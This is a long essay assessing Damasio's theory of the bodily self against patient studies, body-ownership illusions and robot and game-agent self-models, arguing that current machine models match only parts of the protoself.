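*Core-self and affective-self*, a philosophical critique of Damasio and the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp, accepts that the brain may need maps of the whole body to produce a self. It distinguishes the sense of oneself as an object, a body among other physical objects, from the sense of oneself as a subject, the one having the experience. Damasio aims to explain both, but the critique argues that his maps explain only the first, because "the theoretical link" between representing a whole body and being a subject is missing.

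It separates the two by considering an experiment in which people come to feel that a virtual body is theirs. The experiment changes how they answer "Is that body mine?", but it doesn't test whether they are the ones having the experience. A theory could therefore explain how the brain identifies its own body without explaining the subject who has the experience. A point of view doesn't explain the subject either, at least if it means only a geometrical point from which a scene is projected, because a camera has one too.

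The objection applies most directly to the second-order map. A computer in a crash laboratory could record a car's approach, the initial state of a test dummy and the damage the car does to it. This record relates an object to a body and to the change the object causes in that body, but few people would conclude that the computer or the dummy experienced the crash. Damasio would presumably reply that the dummy is not alive and has no homeostasis to disturb. If so, the structure of the map is not enough to explain experience, and the explanation depends on life regulation.

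His published reply addresses a related challenge, the philosopher David Chalmers's "hard problem" of why and how physical processes in the brain give rise to conscious experience. In the text published by Nautilus, Damasio rejects how the question is framed because, he argues, nothing suggests that the brain generates consciousness alone. The rest of the body contributes through feelings, which mix neural and bodily signals. He adds that homeostatic feelings identify the mind with the body without any reasoning. For example, a person who feels hungry doesn't have to work out whose hunger it is.

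Damasio gives a reasonable account of why feelings seem to belong to their owner. His account does less to explain why there are feelings at all, since even with the body included, one can still ask why a mixture of neural and chemical signals should feel like anything. Someone who denies that there is a further question could accept Damasio's answer as it stands, but would need an argument for that denial, and the biology of interoception doesn't provide one.

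Singer and Damasio also argue that feelings must be conscious because otherwise they could not guide adaptive behaviour. Hunger, for instance, makes an animal look for food. But the body corrects many disturbances without feeling, as when the liver releases glucose, and it isn't obvious that a signal must be conscious to influence a more complex action. If conscious feelings do guide behaviour better than unconscious signals, that would explain why evolution preserved them, but not how a map of the body's interior becomes a feeling.

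## What patients and bodily illusions show about shape and interior

Damasio's protoself contains maps of the body's interior and maps of its muscles, skeleton and posture. If an illness destroyed one kind of map and spared the other, the patient's experience would be good evidence about which kind a basic self needs. A few illnesses nearly do this. Bodily illusions offer weaker but more plentiful evidence, because they briefly change how healthy people experience the position or ownership of their bodies.

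### Living without touch or proprioception

At 19, Ian Waterman lost the large, myelinated sensory fibres from his body below the neck after a viral infection. These fibres carry touch and signals from the muscles and joints. Miall, Kitchen and colleagues (2018), in *Proprioceptive loss and the perception, control and learning of arm movements*, tested him at 61, along with two women with similar losses, GL and WL. Waterman had no touch or proprioception below the collar, but he could still feel pain and temperature, which depend on thinner fibres. His motor nerves, balance organs and neck muscles worked normally. The loss is selective. In a nerve sample from GL, fibres wider than 6.5 thousandths of a millimetre made up only 1.6% of the total, according to *On the Auditory-Proprioception Substitution Hypothesis*.

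Waterman's motor nerves were unharmed, but at first he could not make a controlled movement. Over several years, he taught himself to move again by watching his limbs and thinking about what they were doing, which *Control of wrist movement in deafferented man* describes as mental control with visual supervision. He also imagines where his limbs should be and plans every action in advance, even sitting. According to his report in *Motor output variability, deafferentation, and putative deficits in kinesthetic reafference*, a head cold forces him to go to bed because he can't move if he can't think. He walked unaided for many years but later used a wheelchair for anything beyond a few metres. Neither GL nor WL regained the ability to walk unaided.

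All three could still learn new movements. Miall and colleagues had them reach for a target while holding a robotic handle that pushed the hand sideways, harder the faster it moved (10 newtons for each metre per second). They couldn't see their arms, but a cursor showed the handle's position, and all three corrected their errors from trial to trial. They could report the direction of the push as well as healthy people could when they saw the cursor, but needed a stronger push without it. Healthy people who could rely only on the motion of their heads needed a push of about that strength too, so the patients may have detected the force on their arms partly by how it shook their heads.

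Waterman may therefore still have a body schema. He had 19 years to learn his body's proportions before the illness, and he can still see where his limbs are. In Hoffmann's terms, he lost the main source of his short-term body representation, but his long-term representation may have survived. His situation is almost the reverse of the small robot arm's, which needs joint angles but no cameras after training.

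Waterman's case shows that a conscious self can persist without continuous proprioceptive signals from the trunk and limbs, but not that it can exist without any representation of the body frame. The muscles of his eyes and neck still send signals, so what Damasio calls the maps of the sensory portals are probably close to normal. GL's case is a stricter test because she has no sensation from her neck muscles or lower face, but she too has sight and a sense of balance.

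The case also does not show that the interior map kept his self intact. That hypothesis is reasonable, since he kept many fibres that Damasio considers interoceptive, but the tests covered pain and temperature, which are only a small part of what Damasio includes in the interior.

### Damage to the brain stem and the insula

Damage to the upper brain stem can cause a coma, and Damasio treats this as his main evidence that consciousness begins there. Waterman remained fully conscious after losing most of his proprioception, while a much smaller injury in the brain stem can end consciousness. The upper brain stem also maps the state of the body, and according to Damasio and Carvalho (2013), the brain uses these maps to stop a corrective response once the problem is fixed.

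But damage to the upper brain stem is a poor test of whether the interior map is necessary, because it can affect other functions too. The region contains nuclei that keep the rest of the brain awake, so the coma might result from a loss of arousal. Damasio also holds that the brain stem combines signals from the interior with signals about posture and the outside world, so an injury there could disrupt all three.

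Damage to the front of the pons, in the middle of the brain stem, can leave a person almost completely paralysed but conscious. This condition, called locked-in syndrome, makes it unlikely that coma results simply from losing control of the muscles. It doesn't help distinguish the role of arousal from that of mapping the body's interior.

Damage to the insula, where Damasio places the cortical part of the interior map, provides more selective evidence. Some researchers had proposed that the insula is necessary and sufficient for human feelings. Damasio, Damasio and Tranel (2013), in *Persistence of Feelings and Sentience after Bilateral Damage of the Insula*, tested this proposal on a man known as patient B. In 1975, when he was 48, herpes simplex encephalitis destroyed the insula on both sides of his brain. Damasio and his colleagues found all aspects of feeling intact, and they suggest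 that basic feelings arise first below the cortex, which then repeats them and relates them to processes such as decision-making and imagination.

*Designing Brains for Pain* argues that the case is hard to interpret. Patient B still had other cortical areas involved in pain, including the secondary somatosensory cortex on both sides. The researchers did not have precise measurements of his lesions, systematic tests of his sensitivity to painful stimuli or recordings of his brain activity during pain. Damasio and colleagues acknowledged that undamaged cortex might have produced his pain, perhaps after taking over functions from the damaged areas.

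The lack of pain tests matters less now because a second patient, known as Roger, has been tested. He has damage to both insulae, the anterior cingulate cortex and the amygdala. Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues (2015), in *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage*, assessed his pain by what he said, his facial expressions, the sounds he made, his withdrawal from the stimulus and his autonomic responses. His pain was intact on all measures and sometimes excessive.

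Roger also took part in an earlier study, *Preserved Self-Awareness following Extensive Bilateral Brain Damage to the Insula* (Philippi, Feinstein and colleagues, 2012). His self-awareness was largely preserved, although amnesia had partly affected his "autobiographical self". Damasio's theory would predict this, since the autobiographical self needs structures that the core self doesn't.

Together, the two patients are good evidence that the insula is not necessary for feeling. They are much weaker evidence that the brain stem is sufficient, because both men kept a large amount of cortex. The evidence is also limited to these two patients, and researchers at the University of Iowa, where Damasio used to work, contributed to all three studies.

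### Illusions of owning a hand or a body

In the rubber-hand illusion, an experimenter hides a person's hand, puts a rubber one in view and strokes both with brushes at the same time. Many people soon feel that the rubber hand is their own. The illusion usually starts after 10 to 12 seconds, and a delay of more than 300 milliseconds between the two brushes breaks it, according to *Synchronous motor imagery and visual feedback of finger movement*. Synchronized strokes aren't enough to produce the illusion. *Scrambled body differentiates body part ownership from the full body illusion* notes that it fails if the experimenter rotates the rubber hand by 90 degrees or replaces it with a stick. The brain seems to compare the visible hand with the real hand's current posture and with a stored expectation of what a hand looks like.

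Researchers measure the rubber hand illusion in two main ways. They ask people how far they agree with statements such as "It seemed like the rubber hand was my hand", and they ask them to point to where they feel their hidden hand is. In *Influence of interoception and body movement on the rubber hand illusion* (Kaneno, Pasqualotto and Ashida, 2024), 20 students rated ownership on a scale from −3 to 3. The median was 1.63 when the brushes moved together and 0 when they moved out of time. The students also pointed closer to the rubber hand after synchronous stroking, with an effect size (Cohen's d) of 0.36. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages in standard deviations, and by convention 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. Papers differ in which standard deviation they use, so values from different papers are only roughly comparable.

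A person can feel that a rubber hand is theirs without misjudging where their own hand is. With the brushes, students who reported more ownership also tended to show a larger shift in where they felt their own hand was (r = 0.66). Another 20 students tapped a finger while a stick made the rubber finger tap with it. They also reported owning the rubber hand, but the felt position of their own hand hardly changed.

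The illusion also works with a whole body. In *Perceptual illusion of body-ownership within an immersive realistic environment enhances memory accuracy*, 30 participants saw a mannequin being touched while their own bodies were touched, either in time with the mannequin or out of time. On average, they agreed that the mannequin felt like their own body only when the touches were in time, and the difference between the conditions was large (d = 0.84).

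These experiments show that matching signals from sight, touch and proprioception can change which hand or body feels like one's own. They can't show that a basic self depends on this matching, because they don't change who is having the experience. The participants' brains also keep receiving signals about heartbeat, breathing and blood chemistry, so the experiments don't test whether a self could exist without those signals.

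### A hand that flashes with the heartbeat

Keisuke Suzuki and colleagues replaced the brush with a signal from inside the body. Participants watched a virtual image of their hand flash in or out of time with their heartbeat. The illusion was stronger when the flashes were in time. The effect on felt hand position was d = 0.59, which Vabba, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) later used to choose their sample size in *The Vagus Nerve as a Gateway to Body Ownership*. Jane Aspell and colleagues reported a similar effect with a whole virtual body.

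Vabba and colleagues tested 27 people with a virtual hand that either flashed or was stroked by a virtual brush for two minutes. In one session, a mild current stimulated a part of the ear that the vagus nerve supplies. In the other, a sham, the current went to the earlobe, which the nerve doesn't supply. In the sham session, people felt their hand to be closer to the virtual one, and reported more ownership of it, when the flashes or brushstrokes were synchronised than when they weren't. The published test statistics correspond to d of about 0.88 for position and 0.68 for ownership. With vagus stimulation, neither difference was significant.

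Vabba and colleagues suggest that the stimulation made people more attuned to their real bodies and so less open to the illusion. This explains the results with brushstrokes better than those with flashes. If the stimulation made heartbeats easier to sense, the match between heartbeat and flash should have become clearer and the illusion stronger, as they had predicted might happen. They tested heartbeat perception only before the stimulation, so they have no direct evidence that the stimulation improved it.

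Other experiments with heartbeat-timed images have produced mixed results. In *The influence of cardiac synchronisation on self-attribution to external objects* (2024), men assigned pleasant and unpleasant pictures to targets that pulsed in or out of time with their hearts. The researchers expected them to assign the pleasant pictures to the targets that pulsed in time, as if these belonged to the self. They didn't, whether the target was an image of a palm or a plain sphere. The measure was indirect, though, and the men didn't know that the pulses followed their heartbeats. *Interoception and Empathy Impact Perspective Taking* found that an outline flashing in time with the heartbeat made people faster at imagining themselves in a virtual body's position, but only if they scored high on empathy and the body was facing them.

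Even the positive results don't clearly show that the interior map contributes to ownership. Vabba and colleagues mention that people might feel their pulse in their fingers. The flashing hand would then work much like the brush, by matching what people see with what they feel in their skin. The timing of the flashes may also affect vision. According to *The Mind From Within*, a review from August 2026, people are worse at detecting images that appear in time with their heartbeats, and the insula responds to them less strongly. The two conditions therefore differ in how visible the flashes are as well as in whether they match the heartbeat.

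Testing Waterman or GL could help distinguish these explanations. Neither has touch in the hands, so if a flashing virtual hand still felt like their own, feeling a pulse in the fingertips could not be the reason.

### Does sensing one's heartbeat protect against the illusion?

In 2011 Manos Tsakiris and colleagues reported that people who were good at sensing their heartbeats were less susceptible to the rubber-hand illusion. Tsakiris later proposed that this was because signals from the interior anchor such people in their own bodies. If so, those signals would stabilise a sense of the body's shape that sight and touch can easily change.

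The usual test asks people to count their heartbeats without taking their pulse and scores them by

accuracy = 1 − |recorded beats − reported beats| / recorded beats.

Someone who reports 30 beats when the sensor has recorded 40 scores 0.75.

In *Revisiting the relationship between illusory hand ownership induced by visuotactile synchrony*, Yamagata, Ichikawa and colleagues (2023) searched 93 articles that cited the 2011 study and mentioned the illusion. None reported a rigorous replication of its result on ownership. The researchers then analysed their own data and a dataset from Horváth and colleagues with a model that estimates how much the illusion changes between someone who can't sense their heartbeat at all and someone who senses it perfectly. A negative value would support the 2011 result.

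Three more studies tested the same relationship. *Absence of reliable physiological signature of illusory body ownership* (2021) and Kaneno and colleagues divided people into better and worse heartbeat counters. In *Interoception, alexithymia, and motor congruency* (2026), Savickaite, Gupta and Kannan used a virtual hand that either copied the participant's pinching movement or made the opposite one.

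| Study | People | Relation between heartbeat accuracy and the illusion |
|---|---|---|
| Yamagata and colleagues, own data | 50 | 0.33 (95% interval −2.25 to 2.98) |
| Yamagata and colleagues, data from Horváth and colleagues | 58 | 0.28 (95% interval −1.29 to 1.85) |
| *Absence of reliable physiological signature of illusory body ownership* | 34 | No significant difference in felt position (d = 0.25) or ownership |
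| Kaneno and colleagues, brushed hand | 20 | No significant difference in ownership (d = 0.16) |
| Savickaite and colleagues | 26 | Weak positive trend when the movements matched |

None of these results supports the 2011 finding, and the last one trends in the opposite direction, but they don't rule out a modest relationship. With Kaneno and colleagues' two groups of ten, the 95% interval around d = 0.16 runs from roughly −0.8 to 1.1, which includes large effects in both directions. In Yamagata and colleagues' experiment, only 12 of the 50 participants clearly experienced the illusion, perhaps because the rubber hand was too soft and was covered by a thick glove. Horváth and colleagues' data are more informative because 31 of 58 participants clearly experienced the illusion. In that dataset, heartbeat accuracy explained about 2% of the variation in susceptibility.

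Results may also depend on how interoception is measured. In Kaneno and colleagues' finger-tapping experiment, ownership was unrelated to heartbeat counting but stronger in people who said they often noticed sensations inside their bodies.

The failed replications remove what had seemed good evidence that the interior stabilises the bodily self. They barely weaken Damasio's theory, however, because he claims that maps of the interior underlie the self, and all the participants had working maps. He does not claim that people who can count their heartbeats have a more stable self. A person can regulate their blood pressure well and still count their heartbeats badly.

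### Is the basic self a whole body or a regulated interior?

Olaf Blanke and Thomas Metzinger (2009), in *Full-body illusions and minimal phenomenal selfhood*, propose an account of the basic self that gives no priority to the body's interior. They argue that the rubber-hand illusion concerns only part of the body, whereas a self is a single whole. In their account, the simplest conscious self identifies with a body as a whole, experiences itself as being at a particular place and time, and has a first-person perspective, which can be as simple as a point from which it experiences the world. Someone having an out-of-body experience, for example, may seem to look down from the ceiling at their own body on the bed, and so feel that they are somewhere other than where their heart and gut are.

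This is a serious alternative to Damasio's account because it fits the same patients. Waterman could see his body, sense which way was up and look out from behind his own eyes, so he presumably met all three conditions. Patient B and Roger could too. A patient in a coma meets none of them, whatever the cause. Damasio's theory also fits all these cases, so they can't be used to choose between the two.

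The philosopher Metzinger has also discussed the four-legged Cornell robot, which inferred its own layout from movement and tilt. He accepts that it had a self-model but regards the model as unconscious. On his theory, a self-model becomes conscious only if it belongs to a single, coherent model of reality that is centred on a subject and available to the whole system. The self-model must also be "transparent", meaning the system experiences what the model represents without recognising the model as a model, as when a person looking at their arm experiences an arm rather than a representation of one.

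The robot's model met few of these requirements. Nothing in the system represented a subject perceiving a world. The robot couldn't recognise its self-model as a model either, so the transparency requirement does less to exclude it than the requirement that the self-model be integrated into a larger model. If Metzinger is right, the robot had no experience for the model to shape. His reasons also concern how the model relates to the rest of the system, so adding a battery sensor would not by itself change his verdict.

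Anil Seth and Manos Tsakiris (2018), in *Being a Beast Machine*, instead base selfhood on the body's interior. They argue that the brain constantly predicts signals from inside the body, mainly to control the body rather than to find out what it is like. When someone stands up, for instance, the brain has to adjust blood pressure quickly or the person may faint. It needs to predict and correct the pressure, but it doesn't need an accurate picture of the arteries.

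Seth and Tsakiris use this difference to explain two features of being a self. A cup seems to have a back we could see, because the brain predicts how the cup would look if we turned it. The self doesn't seem to be that kind of object, which makes sense if the underlying predictions are about how well regulation is going rather than about shape. The self also seems stable over time, perhaps because the brain has to keep the predicted variables within a narrow range. The theory can explain these features, but that isn't evidence for it, and the failed heartbeat replications have weakened one source of experimental support.

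Damasio and Seth agree that the body's interior is important but disagree about the role of prediction. In *What's So Hard About Understanding Consciousness?*, a conversation between the two in Nautilus, Damasio says that an organism with access to information from its interior would be conscious, "prediction or no prediction". Seth replies that predictions bring about conscious experiences, and that it is an empirical question whether simpler interactions between brain and body would be enough. He also thinks some predictive control of the body could happen unconsciously. If so, regulating an interior by prediction is not sufficient for a self.

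Fuchs (2020), in *The Circularity of the Embodied Mind*, also treats the body's interior as primary, but rejects the idea that the brain maps it. He thinks self-regulation gives rise to a basic feeling of being alive, and that without it a living body would be no different from a robot's. Brain and body form a continuous loop, and Damasio himself has described bodily signals as extensions of the flesh. Fuchs concludes that no part of such a loop can represent another, because he uses "representation" in much the same strict sense as Hoffmann.

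Fuchs has found a real tension in Damasio's language, but his conclusion is too strong. A thermostat's sensor is in a loop with the room and can still give the wrong temperature. Damasio also proposes that the brain can sometimes simulate a bodily state without producing it in the body, which he calls an "as-if body loop". If Damasio is right, an interior map can stand in for an absent state, as the strict sense requires.

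A patient with the opposite condition to Waterman's, who had lost all sensing of the body's interior but kept touch, proprioception and wakefulness, would be more informative. Damasio, Seth and Tsakiris would expect such a patient to have a severe loss of self. Blanke and Metzinger could expect the self to survive, as long as the person still identified with a body, felt located somewhere and had a point of view. A single nerve disease is unlikely to cause this condition, because signals from the interior reach the brain by several routes, including the blood.

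## Comparing the robot's body model with each layer of Damasio's self

Robots with learned body models have information similar to that of a hypothetical patient who could sense posture and touch but nothing inside the body. The small arm's shape model covers where the arm is and how much space it fills, but not heat, charge or wear. The resemblance is limited because the patient would still have a living body to regulate and a brain that had developed with signals from inside the body.

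Damasio's 2010 version of the protoself has three kinds of map, and a robot's body model could resemble one kind without resembling the others. The standards of content, role and physical process apply separately to each kind of map and to each higher layer of the self.

### Interior maps

Neurologists call it a double dissociation when one injury impairs ability A but not B, and another impairs B but not A. This is good evidence that the abilities depend on different things. A similar test can show whether two maps have different content.

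In the imaginary arm from the explanation of the shape model, the forearm points straight forward, and a certain point above it is 3 cm from its surface. If software also kept a map of the temperature in each motor, that map would change when the elbow motor heated up from 40°C to 95°C. With the arm in the same posture, the shape model would still output 3 cm, because its only inputs are the joint angles and the point's coordinates.

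Now the motor stays at 40°C, but something bends the forearm upwards by 45 degrees at its midpoint. The shape model's output doesn't change at first, because the joint angles are still the same. Once the software has retrained the model on images of the bent arm, the output should change. The point is 2 cm in front of the bend and 6 cm above it, so

s = (6 cos 45° − 2 sin 45°) − 3 = −0.2 cm,

and the point is now just inside the forearm. The temperature map stays as it was.

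| Condition | Shape model's output | Temperature map, elbow |
|---|---|---|
| Straight forearm, cool motor | 3 cm | 40°C |
| Straight forearm, hot motor | 3 cm | 95°C |
| Bent forearm, cool motor, retrained model | −0.2 cm | 40°C |

Heat and shape can still affect each other. A 20 cm aluminium link would lengthen by about a quarter of a millimetre if it warmed by 55°C, and a bent link might make a motor work harder and heat up. A much more accurate shape model could detect the expansion, but only as a change in length, with no information about whether the heat would damage the motor.

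The robot's model of its shape therefore differs in content from Damasio's maps of the body's interior. It can't serve the same role, because software can't use it to keep a temperature within limits. It also differs in physical process, because it has no contact with the chemistry of a living body.

Whether a robot has interoception is better judged by what its sensors measure and how it uses the readings than by where the sensors are. Sherrington could reasonably go by location because the receptors that monitor an animal's viscera are in or near the viscera, but robot designers can put a sensor almost anywhere. Joint-angle sensors are inside the casing, as was the tilt sensor in the Cornell robot's trunk, but they measure posture and orientation. An infrared camera across the room can measure a motor's temperature. A thermometer inside the robot would not be enough if the software only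 logged the motor's temperature for a technician, because the reading would match interoception in content but not in role. The role would be closer if a controller used the reading to slow the motor before it overheated.

Such a role doesn't require feeling. Damasio and Carvalho suggest that central maps of the body's state may have evolved before feelings, since the nervous system can use them to detect and correct imbalances that the organism doesn't feel. So a robot's temperature map could match an interior map in content and in part of its role even if the robot felt nothing.

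### The schema of head, trunk and limbs

The robots' body models seem closest to what Damasio calls the master organism maps, the schema of the whole body. The Cornell robot's model listed the body's parts, their sizes and how they attached. The small arm's model gives the space the body fills. Combined with joint readings, this model covers both the body's stable layout and its changing posture. The protoself also maps relatively stable aspects of the organism and updates those maps from moment to moment.

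Damasio notes that the body-sensing parts of the brain always map the same body. A trained shape model also represents only one body, but for a different reason. Nerves and blood connect a brain to its own body, while a network models whichever body supplied its training data. If Chen and colleagues had recorded a different arm, the same network would have modeled that arm, and it could have run on a computer in another building.

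Even so, one can object that Damasio's body schema belongs to a self only through its tie to the interior maps. In a passage from his 1999 book, quoted in Yanase's *Damasio (2000) The Feeling of What Happens* (2012), he describes the structures that hold the proto-self's maps as "intimately involved in the process of regulating the state of the organism". In the Nautilus excerpt from his 2021 book, he writes that each sensory system, by itself, is devoid of conscious experience. He also thinks the brain stem can provide a working protoself when the cortical maps are badly damaged, but he doesn't suggest that a body schema could do so without an interior.

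Damasio left the cerebellum out of the proto-self, which strengthens the objection. Many neuroscientists think the cerebellum contains predictive models of the body that help control movement, and robots use their self-models for a similar purpose.

This objection is right about role but doesn't affect content. A tourist's street map can have the same content as an ambulance dispatcher's, although only the dispatcher's helps to save lives. So it is fair to say that a robot's model resembles one component of the protoself in content, but misleading to say that the robot has part of a protoself if that suggests a simple kind of self. The missing tie would matter less on an account like Blanke and Metzinger's, which gives the body's interior no priority, but their account is a rival to Damasio's.

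The physical processes differ less sharply here than they do for the interior maps. Singer and Damasio compare the fast, all-or-nothing signals of myelinated circuits with deep learning networks, and they list proprioception among the functions that rely on these circuits. But the comparison is loose, because the shape model's output varies smoothly with the joint angles, and the planner depends on this smoothness. In this respect the network is more like what Singer and Damasio call analogue. That doesn't make it interoceptive, since the signals of the eye's light-sensitive cells also vary smoothly and those cells aren't interoceptive.

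### The sensory portals

Damasio's portal maps help to give an image a point of view. The silhouette-trained arm's model also includes a point of view, because it predicts which parts of the arm would be hidden from the camera. But the camera is a metre away from the arm, and the designers fixed its position in advance. The model therefore can't represent the camera turning, whereas a portal map has to track the eyes and neck as they turn.

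The legged robot with a camera on its body is a closer match. Its model predicts how the trunk will move, and the camera moves with the trunk, so the model indirectly predicts how the viewpoint will move. But it doesn't map the camera and its mount separately. If the mount slipped and the camera tipped down by 5 degrees, the image of the floor would shift much as it would if the trunk had pitched forwards. People who look down don't usually feel that they are falling, partly because the brain has information about the muscles of the eyes and neck.

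A robot with a camera on a motorised neck could use the neck's joint angles to make the same correction. The angles would then match the portal maps in content and serve part of the same role. None of the self-models described so far uses neck angles this way.

### Does a collision give the robot a core self?

The core self needs more than a map of the body. In a passage from his 1999 book, quoted by Tougaw, Damasio writes that consciousness consists in constructing the knowledge that the organism is relating to an object and that the object is changing the organism.

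Suppose a toolbox falls on the robot's arm and bends the forearm. The old model's predictions no longer match the camera images, so the software flags an anomaly and retrains the model. The software has now represented the body before and after the change, which is part of what Damasio requires. But neither model represents the toolbox. The anomaly is only a number, such as an average error of 4 cm. If a researcher had replaced the straight link with an equally bent one, as Hu and colleagues did, the error and the retrained model could have been the same.

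The planner that moved the small arm around a cube represents an object. It has the positions of points on the cube and uses the self-model to check whether the arm would touch them. This relates the object to the body, but only in space. The planner doesn't represent how a collision with the cube would affect the arm.

In Damasio's account, an object can change the protoself without touching the body, as a speeding car does when the eyes and neck adjust to follow it. A robot that turns its camera to follow a ball partly fits this description, since the ball causes the robot's joint angles to change and the robot's sensors register the new angles. But a system can register a change without representing what caused it. According to Yanase, Damasio says in his 1999 book that only second-order maps can capture the causal relationship between object and organism.

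Engineers could add something like a second-order map. A program could store the body models from before and after the impact, the camera's record of the toolbox, and the time of contact. It could then learn to predict which other falling objects would bend the arm. The result would match much of the content Damasio describes and would contain more than any published self-model.

The program would record a change in the robot's frame, but the robot would still lack what the object is supposed to modify, because it would have no map of its interior and no primordial feeling that could become a feeling of knowing the object. Damasio's example of a person paralysed by curare is almost the reverse, because the object can no longer make the person move but can still change the state of the viscera.

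### Why prediction error is not valence

A robot's prediction error is the difference between what its model predicts and what its sensors record. It can resemble a simple form of pain, because it rises when a leg breaks and falls as the robot adapts, but it doesn't measure valence, which is how good or bad a state is for the organism in it. According to Damasio and Damasio, a homeostatic feeling such as hunger indicates how well the organism's life is going and can prompt it to look for what it lacks.

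Prediction error and harm can each occur without the other. The motor at 95°C may be about to fail, but the shape model's predictions are as accurate as before. When Chen and colleagues attached a stick to their robot arm, prediction error rose although nothing was broken, and the longer reach might have been an advantage for some tasks. When Hu and colleagues retrained the legged robot's model, the error fell although the leg was still short, so if prediction error were pain, retraining would have relieved it without repairing the leg.

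One might reply that valence is a kind of error too. Closer To Truth's *Damasio's Homeostatic Feelings and Emergence of Consciousness* describes homeostatic feelings as representing how close the organism's state is to an ideal, namely homeostasis. Both quantities are indeed differences, but they compare the measured value with different things:

prediction error = measured value − expected value

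homeostatic deviation = measured value − required value

Suppose a motor must stay at or below 80°C. If the software expected 95°C and the motor is at 95°C, the prediction error is zero, but the motor is 15 degrees too hot. If the software expected 75°C and the motor is at 60°C, the prediction error is 15 degrees, but the motor is within its limit.

The direction of change may also matter. *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle* reads Damasio as saying that pleasant feelings register improving chances of survival and reproduction, and unpleasant feelings register worsening chances. On this reading, the robot's equivalent of a pleasant feeling would be a signal that the motor was cooling from 95°C to 85°C, even though 85°C is still too hot. The size of a prediction error doesn't show whether the robot's condition is improving or worsening.

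Theories such as Seth and Tsakiris's, in which the brain regulates the body by predicting its state, raise a more difficult objection. A prediction can then work as a set point. The brain in effect predicts a temperature of about 37°C and acts on the body until the prediction comes true, so a prediction error would also be a sign that something was wrong. But it would be such a sign only because the prediction stayed near the value the body needs. Someone with a fever of 40°C would not get better by learning to expect 40°C. Retraining a robot's shape model does the opposite, because it changes the prediction to fit the damaged body.

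### Old models and memories

After damage, the Cornell robot and the camera-based systems all start from their model of the intact body. Because this old model affects how the robot represents its body now, it might seem to be a simple memory of an earlier self.

For Damasio, though, the autobiographical self depends on implicit memories of many individual experiences, along with an anticipated future. The weights of a network don't record individual experiences. Retraining changes them, and the old values are lost unless somebody keeps a copy. Even with a copy, the robot has no representation that one set of weights came before the other. A person who has lost a leg can remember running and know that the memory is of an earlier body, whereas a robot that reloads its old weights only gets wrong predictions about its present body.

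The Cornell robot's stored readings are a better match than its model, because each belonged to a particular action. New candidate bodies had to fit all the readings so far. But in the companion experiment, a candidate's score was its largest error on any reading, so shuffling the readings would not have changed any score. The software used the readings as data about a body, regardless of where they fell in the robot's history.

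Self-models represent the anticipated future better. The arm's planner works out where the arm would be in poses it has never taken, and the legged robot's planner compares the predicted results of 100 possible commands. In his 1999 book, as Yanase quotes it, Damasio says the sense of self connects planning with the automatic regulation of life. The robots' plans serve tasks that people set, such as touching a ball, and aren't connected to any such regulation.

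Adding dates and descriptions to the stored events would give a robot something more like a biography. That biography would still be incomplete by Damasio's standard, because remembered events need a protoself to act on.

### Looking for a self-model in game-playing agents

Immertreu, Schilling and colleagues looked for Damasio's structures in computer game characters in *Probing for consciousness in machines* (2025). They asked whether an agent that learns to play also develops models of itself and its world, which they regard as necessary but not sufficient for core consciousness.

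The agents learned by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error guided by rewards. Each agent had to find a staircase in a room of 15 × 15 squares, taken from a simplified version of the dungeon game NetHack. It received a reward of 1 for reaching the staircase and lost 0.001 for each step, with a limit of 300 steps. One kind of room had three monsters, another had 15 invisible traps that teleported the agent to a random square, and a dark room called "ultimate" had both.

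After training the agents, the researchers recorded each agent's network activity and true position 230,000 times. They used 200,000 of these records to train probes, which are small classifiers that predict some fact from another network's activity, and the other 30,000 to test them. If a probe predicts the position better than chance, the activity must contain information about the position or something correlated with it.

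In the first experiment, the agent received the whole map and had no memory. In the other two, it received only the squares immediately around it, and its network had a memory that carried information from one step to the next. The researchers also left out positions at the edge of the room, where a view of the wall could have revealed the location. The table gives the range of average accuracies across network layers or types of probe.

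| Agent's input | Empty room | Monsters | Traps | Ultimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole map and nearest 9 × 9 squares, no memory | – | – | 8.0–8.8% | 25.2–35.1% |
| Nearest 5 × 5 squares, with memory | 25.6–37.4% | 58.5–67.4% | 40.6–47.3% | 25.1–30.4% |
| Nearest 3 × 3 squares, with memory | 54.8–59.7% | 49.5–54.7% | 34.0–36.3% | 27.6–30.4% |

Immertreu and colleagues say that accuracy was consistently above chance but don't give a figure for chance. A random guess among 225 squares would be right 0.44% of the time. Their description doesn't make clear whether they scored the row and the column separately. If they did, a random guess would be right 6.7% of the time, and 8.0% would be barely better. A stricter baseline would always guess the square the agent visited most. The accuracies for the agents with memory are probably high enough to beat all of these baselines.

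These results are good evidence that the networks with memory tracked the agent's position. In the middle of an empty room, one 3 × 3 patch of floor looks much like another, so the network has to work out the position partly from earlier steps. But the small standard deviations come from training the probes repeatedly, so they don't measure how much separately trained agents would differ. The study also has no comparison with an untrained network, whose memory might retain some trace of recent movements. And, as with the clusters in LocoFormer's activity, a successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the information. Immertreu and colleagues propose to test this by altering the activity that encodes position and checking whether the agent changes course.

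Working out its position is also a poor test of whether an agent has a self-model, because position is a relation between the agent and the room. A phone can locate itself on a map without any information about its battery. Immertreu and colleagues claim in their abstract that the agent formed "rudimentary world and self models", but they acknowledge in their discussion that the ability to work out one's position is not conclusive evidence and that future research must separate the two kinds of model. They add that a self-model, on Damasio's account, depends on stable internal sensations.

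The agents had no such sensations. The researchers had removed the part of the network that processes the game's status line, where NetHack displays hit points, which measure how much more injury a character can survive. Suppose two games were identical except that a monster's blow left one agent with ten hit points and the other with one. Both networks would receive the same input and, if neither agent died, the same reward. Their activity would therefore be the same, and no one could use a probe to determine which agent was close to death.

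Immertreu and colleagues suggest that the self-model formed implicitly in the network's memory of "internal state trajectories". But this memory is inside the network and need not represent the inside of a body, just as a sensor inside a robot's casing need not measure the robot's internal condition. The agents also had less of a body frame than the robot arm, since each occupied one square and had no parts. *Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* (2025) similarly concludes that the experiment shows structural precursors, but not a full self-model or the emergence of Damasio's three layers.

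### The case for a functionalist reading

Before the game study, two of its researchers, Krauss and Maier, argued in *Will We Ever Have Conscious Machines?* (2020) that a computer program could, at least in principle, implement Damasio's whole theory. They read the theory in a broadly functionalist way. Functionalists hold that a mental state is defined by what it does within a system, not by what the system is made of.

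Damasio's work supports this reading more than his recent emphasis on living tissue might suggest. He explains the core self by what certain maps represent and how they relate to one another, and a program can relate representations in the same way. In 1999 he also held that we are not conscious of the proto-self. If so, a machine could have one without feeling anything. It would need maps of its own state that helped regulate that state, which doesn't obviously require cells.

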